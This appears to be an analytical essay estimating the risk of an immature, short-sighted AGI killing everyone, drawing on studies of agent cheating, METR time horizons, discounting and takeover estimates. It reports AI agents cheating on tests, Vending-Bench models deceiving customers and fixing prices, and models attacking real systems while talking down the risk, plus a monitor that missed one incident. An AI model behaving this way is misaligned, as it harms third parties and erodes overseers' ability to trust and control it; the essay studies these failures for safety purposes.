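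The rates below come partly from Gray Swan and partly from Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
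| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its exact rank means little. But the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is too large for margins of that size to explain.

Newer models from two companies cheated less. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent for Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash had reached 62.8 percent, but every Gemini 4 model stayed below 20 percent. This suggests that developers can train much of the cheating away. Even a low rate can make cheating likely over many tasks, however. If each task carried an independent 0.8 percent chance of cheating, an agent would have about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

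Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a different order among the companies in July. It gave five models cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits and used an automated monitor to look for actions outside them. The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告* that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8. These rates are lower bounds because the monitor could miss cases. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not their targets, and looked for weaknesses in the testing software.

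Some of the models knew the rules they broke. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time when the testers asked them afterwards. These cases fit Critch's distinction between recognizing a norm and adhering to it.

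Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. The same model cooperated more than any other in Affonso's games.

AI systems sometimes act dishonestly because a user asks them to. Affonso cites research by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with 79 to 98 percent of requests to act dishonestly, compared with 42 percent for people. An AGI this compliant might harm others only because someone asked it to, but the scenario requires an AGI that breaks agreements in pursuit of its own aims.

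Cheating might help produce such aims. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If so, a developer that failed to notice cheating in training could end up with a generally less cooperative system, and the Gray Swan results would matter for more than the reliability of test scores.

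### From games to a powerful AGI

The prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of how cooperative a model is, partly because thousands of textbooks explain it. A model can recognize the payoffs even if the moves are named J and F. The textbook solution is to cheat in every round when both players are selfish and know which round is last, so GPT-5 Nano may have been repeating what it learned. A model that cooperates may likewise be repeating the moral that popular accounts usually draw from the game.

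Models may also notice that they are being tested. This could make the results too reassuring, if a model behaves well because it thinks it is being watched. It could equally make them too alarming, if a model launches a missile because it thinks the missile is imaginary, as a harmless person might in a board game. After one set of security tests in 2026, British researchers could not say to what extent the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Without knowing this, testers can't tell whether the results make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

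The most serious gap is that these repeated games don't test how a model would treat someone who could neither reward nor punish it. Players can retaliate, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always did so when the other player had just cheated. People could do little to reward or punish an AGI that was able to kill everyone.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that a model learns two patterns from human writing, and that the situation determines which one appears. One is the everyday kindness between people who will meet again, which they think is why models are helpful by default. The other is how people behave when one side holds all the power, as in colonial treaties, debt traps and blackmail. Training with human feedback makes the kinder pattern more prominent without removing the other.

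They offer this as an interpretation and do not test it. It also leaves out the great deal that people have written about mercy, the protection of children and the duties of the strong, which a model could learn from too. Still, the argument fits several of the experiments. Gemini 3 Pro cheated as soon as punishment became impossible, and Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded its announcements most often when the stakes were high.

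Models may also cooperate only with others like themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. If an AGI cooperated on that basis, it would work well with its own copies but have no particular reason to include people. A high rate of cooperation in games between two AIs could then be a sign of danger, because copies that trusted each other would find it easier to split the work of an attack and keep it secret.

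A more useful experiment would give a model control over a much weaker party that had something the model needed for its task. The weaker party could not retaliate, and the model would have no later dealings with it. The test would also have to look like ordinary work. If models regularly took what they needed and harmed the weaker party, the result would support the second condition far more strongly than any result from the prisoner's dilemma. If they left it alone even under a deadline, and their successors did the same, the result would count against the condition. Economists use a simple version called the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. Affonso included it among the 38 games, but the money is imaginary, so a model that shares it gives up nothing it needs.

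## How far ahead present AI systems plan, and what they overlook

A ten-round game can't show whether a system could carry out a plan that takes months, or whether it would care what happened afterwards. Researchers have measured how far ahead systems can plan (planning horizon) much more thoroughly than how much they care about later outcomes (patience).

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures ability in human working time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model is expected to complete half the time.

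METR first pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. AI agents then try each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If h is the model's horizon and t is the length of the task, the chance of success is

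p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where b sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents usually finish them several times faster, when they succeed at all. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. METR has in mind work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem. Carrying out a long plan involves similar work.

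| Model | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (by November 2026) | about a work week |

The last figure comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report in The Information. METR changed its set of tasks along the way, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but progress has been faster than even informed forecasters expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative.

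The horizon has also been growing faster. METR (2026) used 228 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the November update. If that rate continued, a horizon of 40 hours would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work, in about 20 months.

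### How much weight the figures can bear

A 50 percent chance of success is too low for a plan that has to work. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a METR report in May put the public frontier's time horizon at about 12 hours for 50 percent success and about 1.5 hours for 80 percent. Fitting the curve to those two numbers gives a b of about two thirds and a horizon of about 44 seconds for 99 percent success. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one, so the 44-second estimate only illustrates how slowly reliability improves as tasks get shorter.

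The same gentle slope also means that a model with a 12-hour horizon would have about a 5 percent chance of completing a 1,000-hour task. A careful AGI would not start a war at those odds, but one that misjudged its chances or expected its developer to replace it soon might.

The horizons are uncertain. Cotra gives a wide range for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, largely because METR had few tasks too long for it to complete, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Some doublings are also easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation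 and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged that at least 16 percent of those scored as successes were illegitimate.

A bigger doubt is whether the results carry over to ordinary work, which is messier than a test with a clear pass mark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour assignments without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour assignments, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates ranged from 79 percent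 for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a much harsher conclusion from these data and similar figures from Google. A METR-style projection for September put the horizon at 26.7 hours for 80 percent success. Naam estimates that this was 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes. The comparison is shaky because he had to convert a general capability index into METR's units, and his critics point out that some real assignments may be impossible. If a fifth of even the shortest jobs needed something that only a person could supply, no agent could reach 80 percent at any task length. Naam's basic point still holds, though. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch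 AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

METR has also started testing this kind of work, adding longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

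The gap probably exists because developers can train a model most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. A computer can't check whether an AGI should kill the people who run its power plants, and nobody gets a second attempt at that decision. Current training could well produce the uneven foresight that the scenario needs. But much of the attack would be uncheckable too, which is a problem for the scenario. For example, an AGI can't rehearse a pandemic the way it can repeatedly test a computer program before using it.

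### Running a business for a year

Most of METR's tasks would take a person no more than a few days. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, tested how models perform over months by having them run a simulated vending machine. A model started with $500 and paid $2 a day for the machine's spot. It had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings, none of which was difficult on its own.

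The best models of the time made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. In some, the model acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, or lost track of what it had ordered. In others, it became increasingly erratic and seldom recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business and, when the daily fee was still charged to its account, tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. The failures didn't coincide with the point at which a model's working memory filled up, so forgetting doesn't fully explain them.

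Models now fail differently. Andon Labs released a harder version that lasts a simulated year, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,000 for Opus 4.5. Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn around $63,000, so planning could still improve a lot. But Opus 4.6 drew attention for how it made its money. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. It falsely told suppliers that they had its exclusive business. In a version with several competing machines, it organized an agreement to fix prices.

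The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its balance after a year, which partly excuses its behavior. Still, Anthropic mentions that the later Claude Fable 5 also reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business test after describing the practice as unethical.

A high score in a test like this is very little evidence of patience, because the instructions set a date after which results don't count. Losing a cheated customer who might have come back the following January doesn't affect the model's score.

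### How models discount later rewards

Economists estimate people's patience by asking them to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh put such questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (2024). GPT-3.5 took the earlier reward, however much larger the later one was. GPT-4 weighed the amounts but discounted the future considerably more steeply than people do. Both models were more patient in German and Mandarin, which mark the future tense weakly, than in languages that mark it strongly.

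*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, asked a range of models to choose between $1,000 at once and various amounts one to 60 months later. A constant discount factor δ fitted GPT-4o's choices badly. A hyperbolic curve fitted them closely. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward worth V now is worth

V / (1 + kt)

after a delay of t, where k measures impatience. The fit improved in larger models. People tend to discount this way too, and Mazeika and colleagues think the result is significant because a hyperbolic curve leaves more weight on the distant future.

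Suppose, for illustration, that k is 1 per year. A reward a year away then loses half its value, as it would with a δ of 0.5. After twenty years it still has nearly 5 percent of its value, whereas a δ of 0.5 would leave almost nothing. An AGI that discounts this way could strongly favor rewards it can get this week and still plan for the next century.

Such an AGI would also change its mind. Offered $100 now or $150 in a year, it takes the $100, because the later sum is worth only $75 to it. Offered the same choice ten years ahead, it prefers the $150 in year eleven, which is worth $12.50 to it today, to the $100 in year ten, which is worth about $9.10. When year ten arrives, it takes the $100. It could therefore sincerely promise to keep the peace and break that promise when the time came to keep it. MIRI fears a different failure, in which the AGI keeps its promise only until it no longer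 needs to. People might find this change of mind harder to detect, since the AGI would not have been lying when it made the promise.

None of this shows that models would act impatiently. The $1,000 offered to GPT-4o is imaginary, and the model may be predicting what a person would answer. The effect of switching languages suggests that the answers depend partly on wording. These models are also old by now. A stated preference can predict what an agent does only if it persists when the agent is given a task, and there is some evidence that stated preferences often don't. Fable 5 condemned price-fixing and then took part in it. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in Payne's nuclear games until it had a deadline. A model's choices about imaginary money are probably a worse guide to its behavior than either its stated ethics or its conduct in a simulated war.

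### The 2026 incidents

Anthropic obtained some better evidence by accident. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organizations during security tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a long assessment of what had gone wrong. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

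The incidents involved four models and seven test runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The testers gave each model a fictional target to break into and told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. The models ran without their usual security safeguards, as is normal in such tests, and their instructions didn't list which systems were off limits.

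In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. By September, it no longer trusted these statements. It now names two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could harm someone.

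The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which took 1,881 actions. It spent more than a thousand of them trying different ways around one obstacle, much as Soares would expect of a system that can finish long projects. Its harmful software eventually ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that deliberately run suspicious software in isolation. However, the model also got into one company's live database.

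Anthropic then ran experiments to find out whether Mythos 5 had recognized what it was doing and continued anyway.

- **Could it recognize the evidence?** Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1 percent.
- **Did it know at the start?** Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it chose its plan, it acknowledged this in up to 88 percent of its answers. Later the figure fell to nearly zero.
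- **Did belief affect conduct?** Just before the model committed itself, Anthropic added signs that the target was real. The model then noted this possibility 88 percent of the time instead of about 11 percent. It went ahead about 45 percent of the time in either case.
- **Would anything stop it?** One line stating flatly that the target was on the public internet did. The model never continued by the same route after reading it, although in 22 percent of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

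In one of these exchanges, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it called the 5 percent a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent. An agent should risk causing harm only if the benefit is greater than the harm multiplied by its probability. The harm must therefore be less than 20 times the benefit if the risk is 5 percent, but it can be almost 100 times the benefit if the risk is 1 percent. The model made its plan look acceptable by changing its forecast, without learning anything new. In the cases where it had conceded some risk and Anthropic pressed it, it claimed to be certain after all 56 percent of the time and stopped or cut back only 7 percent of the time.

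The other two cases Anthropic studied closely were milder. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real, got the answer wrong, later realized its mistake and stopped at once. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually kept going when Anthropic reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it didn't have permission.

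Anthropic found no sign that any of the models hid their actions, worked with other agents or pursued anything beyond the assigned exercise.

### A small version of the scenario, or a faulty test

There is a good case for blaming the set-up. Testers told the models to attack something, assured them that nothing was real, and left them able to reach real systems. Similarly, a soldier who fires live rounds that an officer said were blanks isn't usually a murderer.

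But the soldier would be expected to stop when the walls began to splinter, and the 79 percent figure suggests that Mythos 5 had evidence about as clear as that. A separate incident further weakens the excuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so the 30 percent figure may overstate the danger.

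The incidents resemble the scenario in how the error arose. A capable system committed to a plan, then lowered its estimate of the harm as the plan advanced. This is worse than ordinary overconfidence because more evidence didn't correct it. An AGI that reasoned the same way about whether it needed people might become more confident that it didn't as it got closer to killing them.

However, Mythos 5 lacked the motive that the scenario assumes. It had no hostility toward anyone and no goal that lasted beyond the exercise, and it stopped when given an unambiguous statement. A misaligned AGI in the scenario would not be deterred by learning that its victims were real. On this evidence, harming real people mattered a little to Mythos 5, but not enough for it to check whether it was doing so.

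RAND's researchers concluded that an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective. But an AGI with the means to carry out a lethal plan could adopt that objective without hostility, as an exercise, if it had persuaded itself that the people were simulated. It would still have to prepare for months without anyone telling it plainly that they were real, which is unlikely.

A more practical worry is that monitors can miss such incidents. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to look for sabotage and serious recklessness. It would have caught the other incidents but not this one, because it accepted Mythos 5's conclusion that nothing was real. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did catch such behavior reliably.

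### Which is growing faster

The length of the tasks that models can finish has been doubling every few months. Their restraint is also improving, at least in the ways that developers test. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally decreased from one production model to the next, and that adding alignment training reduced it. Cheating rates fell between recent generations at two companies.

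One way to compare the fall from 80 to 30 percent with the doubling in task length is to assume that a model has the same small chance of crossing a line in each hour's worth of work. On that assumption, the chance per hour fell by a factor of about 4.5 between Mythos 5 and its successors. Tasks 4.5 times as long would bring the rate per task back to 80 percent, and with a doubling time of 3.6 months, tasks grow that much in about eight months. To keep the risk per task constant, the chance per hour would have to fall by the same factor every eight months.

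That assumption may be too generous. Anthropic reminded a model that only the systems named in the task were in bounds, then varied how much work the model did between reading the reminder and reaching a harmful step.

| Model's own turns since the reminder | Share of reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model had lost more than half of its restraint after three turns of a run that lasted almost two thousand. If other models behave similarly, a longer planning horizon gives a system more chances to break a rule, and also means that it does more work between being given the rule and having to apply it. Systems would then become less restrained as they became more capable, unless developers trained specifically against this.

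Testers could measure restraint directly, as a time horizon separate from the one for ability. They could state a limit once at the start of a task, make it advantageous to break, and never mention it again. They would then find the length of task at which a model still kept to the limit half the time, or 99 percent of the time, and plot the result beside METR's curve for the same models. If ability rose more steeply than restraint, there would be a danger that models could complete long tasks before they could reliably keep to a limit throughout them.

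A model can keep to a limit without caring about what happens later. To measure whether it cares, the task could include harm to an outsider that the model can prevent only by doing extra work, and the test could vary when the harm would occur. Suppose a model will work for up to 60 minutes to prevent an injury today but only 15 to prevent the same injury two years from now. Then δ² = 15/60 = 0.25, so its yearly discount factor, δ, is 0.5. Unlike a choice about imaginary money, this test would require the model to give up progress on its task, which it has been trained to value.

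Like tests of cooperation, both tests would have to look like ordinary work, and the harm would have to be convincing without being real. Testers could make up for some of the remaining doubt by comparing models under the same conditions, as Anthropic did, instead of relying on any single rate. They could also test the retired models whose weights Anthropic is keeping, so that a graph of restraint over time could include past models as well as new ones.

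## How likely the scenario is

Researchers have estimated the probability of AI takeover, of human extinction and of losing control of an early AGI, but they don't appear to have published an estimate of how much of that risk comes from an AGI that is both uncooperative and short-sighted. The closest estimates mostly give upper limits on this scenario's probability, and only for people who accept the views behind them.

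### The nearest estimates

Critch's estimate comes closest to this scenario. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave about a 35 percent chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first few AGIs and die out. He placed 28 of those percentage points before 2030, meaning that events before then would make extinction inevitable and that the last people would die before 2040. His estimate therefore includes AGIs that take years to kill everyone, and both patient, scheming AGIs and reckless ones.

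Critch gave a further 50 percent to extinction through AGIs gradually replacing people across the economy, which left 15 percent for survival. He therefore thought humanity had a 65 percent chance of surviving the arrival of AGI but, if it did, a 77 percent chance of dying out later. Quoting his total of 85 percent as the risk from a rogue early AGI would more than double his estimate of that risk, which was 35 percent.

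Greenblatt starts from a later point, after misaligned AIs have already taken over. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he puts the chance of extinction in that case at about 25 percent, nearly all of it from three causes:

- about 15 points from the AIs' industrial expansion
- about 4 points from AIs that actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing
- about 5 points from killing people to win power or hold on to it

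When takeover stops short of extinction, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. Including the cases that end in extinction, the expected death toll is about half of humanity.

Greenblatt's reasoning behind the 15 points gives a rough idea of how much immaturity matters. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 15 percent chance that such a motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, make mistakes or be caught in an industrial race. So the motive is missing in 15 percent of takeovers, and present but too weak in about 13 percent. If the extinctions divide in the same proportion, impatience, error and racing account for about 7 of the 15 points. Adding the 5 points for killing people to win or keep power gives 12, or about half of his total.

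That is a high upper limit on this scenario's share, because a mature AGI could also join a race or kill people to win. The limit also applies only after a takeover, and Greenblatt thinks most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively in the near future. Barnett's figure is much lower, at around 5 percent. MIRI is mainly worried about superintelligence, so someone could accept its estimate and still think an immature AGI is unlikely to kill everyone.

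Estimates of the risk can depend heavily on how the question is worded. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as giving a 10 percent chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" within 20 years, and also as putting the risk of "the existential threat" above 50 percent. He may have changed his mind between the two statements, but only the 10 percent estimate had a time limit and clearly referred to extinction.

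In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10 percent but considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility. Most people at such a summit already took these risks seriously, so their estimates are probably higher than those of AI researchers in general.

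*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older exercise that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger to find out why they disagreed. The concerned experts gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records on other questions, gave 0.12 percent.

Christiano's latest estimates cover a much shorter period. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years. He thought takeover was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. By takeover he meant that AIs would make the decisions and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is a much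 weaker claim than that humanity would go extinct.

A week later, in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said the risk of AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but Constantin (2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen.

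| Who | Estimate | Conditional on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | 35% | Nothing | Extinction after losing control of one of the first AGIs |
| Critch | A further 50% | Nothing | Extinction through gradual replacement |
| Greenblatt | About 25% | Takeover by misaligned AIs | Extinction within 300 years |
| Barnett | Around 5% | AI transforming the economy this century | Extinction directly caused by misaligned AGI |
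| MIRI's research leadership | Over 90% | No aggressive policy response soon | Extinction |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Median 25% | Nothing | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |
| Concerned experts | 20% | Nothing | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 |
| Sceptical forecasters | 0.12% | Nothing | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 |
| Christiano | About 10% | Nothing | Takeover within a year |
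| Christiano | About 50% | Development at full speed | Takeover within three years |

Multiplying a takeover estimate by Greenblatt's 25 percent gives a rough figure for extinction. Christiano's takeover estimates of 50 percent and 10 percent give about 12 percent and 2.5 percent. Their definitions of takeover don't fully match, because Greenblatt excludes AIs that gained their power through trade and largely kept their deals, while Christiano's definition could include them.

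Most of the takeover risk that Christiano estimates also seems to come from something more capable than an early AGI. If developers do not slow down, he sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and puts the risk of takeover at significantly more than 10 percent. If only a superintelligence could take over that soon, he must think it would do so at least 30 percent of the time. An early AGI might account for very little of the takeover risk.

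### Multiplying the conditions

Another way to estimate the scenario is to take its four conditions in order and ask how likely each one is if the earlier ones hold. Being able to kill everyone is not the same as doing it, so the calculation needs a fifth factor:

P(scenario) = P(M) × P(U | M) × P(I | M, U) × P(A | M, U, I) × P(K | M, U, I, A)

M means that at least one of the first AGIs is misaligned. U means that at least one of the misaligned AGIs is also uncooperative, and I means that at least one of the misaligned, uncooperative AGIs is impatient or foresees consequences poorly. A means that such an AGI can kill everyone, and K means that it does. The vertical bar means "given".

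The inputs below are invented. A pessimist might accept one set and a sceptic the other.

| Factor | Pessimist | Sceptic | Pessimist's figure divided by sceptic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Uncooperative | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Impatient or short-sighted | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Able to kill everyone | 50% | 2% | 25 |
| Kills everyone | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| **Product** | **7.2%** | **0.0036%** | **2,000** |

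The sceptic's result is about one in 28,000. Both results fit within the published totals. The pessimist's is about a fifth of Critch's 35 percent, so most of that 35 percent could come from AGIs that scheme patiently. The sceptic's is about a thirtieth of the 0.12 percent that the sceptical forecasters gave for all kinds of AI catastrophe combined.

Ability accounts for more of the gap between the sceptic and the pessimist than any other factor. If the sceptic adopted only the pessimist's 50 percent for ability, the sceptic's result would rise to 0.09 percent. If the pessimist adopted the sceptic's 2 percent, the pessimist's result would fall to about 0.3 percent. Adopting the pessimist's figure for misalignment instead would raise the sceptic's result only to about 0.016 percent. If a different sceptic thought an engineered pandemic was easy but misalignment very unlikely, the gap would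 come mainly from misalignment. But a sceptic has good reasons to put ability very low, because reaching every survivor would be difficult and the AGI would depend on people to run its power plants.

The sceptic gives a higher figure for immaturity than the pessimist does. Someone who expects early AGIs to be crude will readily believe that they are short-sighted but will doubt that they could carry out a worldwide attack.

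For the same reason, it would be a mistake to use an estimate of how able early AGIs will be in general. Suppose the sceptic gives a mature AGI a 30 percent chance of being able to kill everyone. With 60 percent immature and 40 percent mature, the average is about 13 percent. Using that instead of 2 percent would make the scenario look more than six times as likely as the sceptic thinks it is. The pessimist would make a smaller error. If a mature AGI had a 90 percent chance of being able, the average would be 74 percent instead of 50, and the result would be about one and a half times what it should be.

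The last factor depends on immaturity too, since impatience usually makes an attack less likely and overconfidence makes one more likely.

Multiplying many probabilities like this can also make a risk look too small, because people hesitate to enter very high numbers even when they are nearly certain. Entering 90 percent instead of 99 percent for each of five factors lowers the product from 95 percent to 59 percent. The result also covers only one route to extinction, so a low figure doesn't imply a low risk from patient AGIs or gradual replacement.

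### Why METR judged present risk to be low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they could hide from testers, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior. It thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

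In METR's October assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

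METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

A verdict of "low" reassures people less if the same methods might have produced it anyway. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is really high. Suppose also that the methods give a verdict of "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low, and 60 percent of the time when it is high. After a verdict of "low", the chance that the risk is high is

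(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95),

or about 14 percent. The verdict has removed less than a third of the original doubt.

Like METR's researchers, Cotra (2026) finds the available methods weak. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to seize control. She thinks it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even for a few months ahead. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved the models or only taught them to pass the tests.

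### What happens as capabilities grow

METR's review implies that, of the five factors, A is the main one keeping the risk low. If the sceptic's figure for A rose from 2 to 50 percent, the scenario would become 25 times as likely, even if no model became more hostile. To keep the risk unchanged, developers would have to reduce the product of the other four factors to a twenty-fifth of its value. Better alignment training and safeguards could help, but METR did not find the existing ones strong enough to be the main reason for confidence in July's models.

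*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from July's models was low. This time METR had extensive access to private data and thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Models that speed up AI research could raise A for their successors faster than developers improve safeguards. Anthropic lists possible sudden changes in capabilities and behavior with scale as a limitation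 of its assessment.

METR's verdict is compatible with Christiano's 10 percent, because METR was judging models that existed in July, while Christiano was including systems that nobody had built yet. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. Those results are a reason to doubt that capabilities will stay limited for long, though they don't show that an AI could kill everyone.

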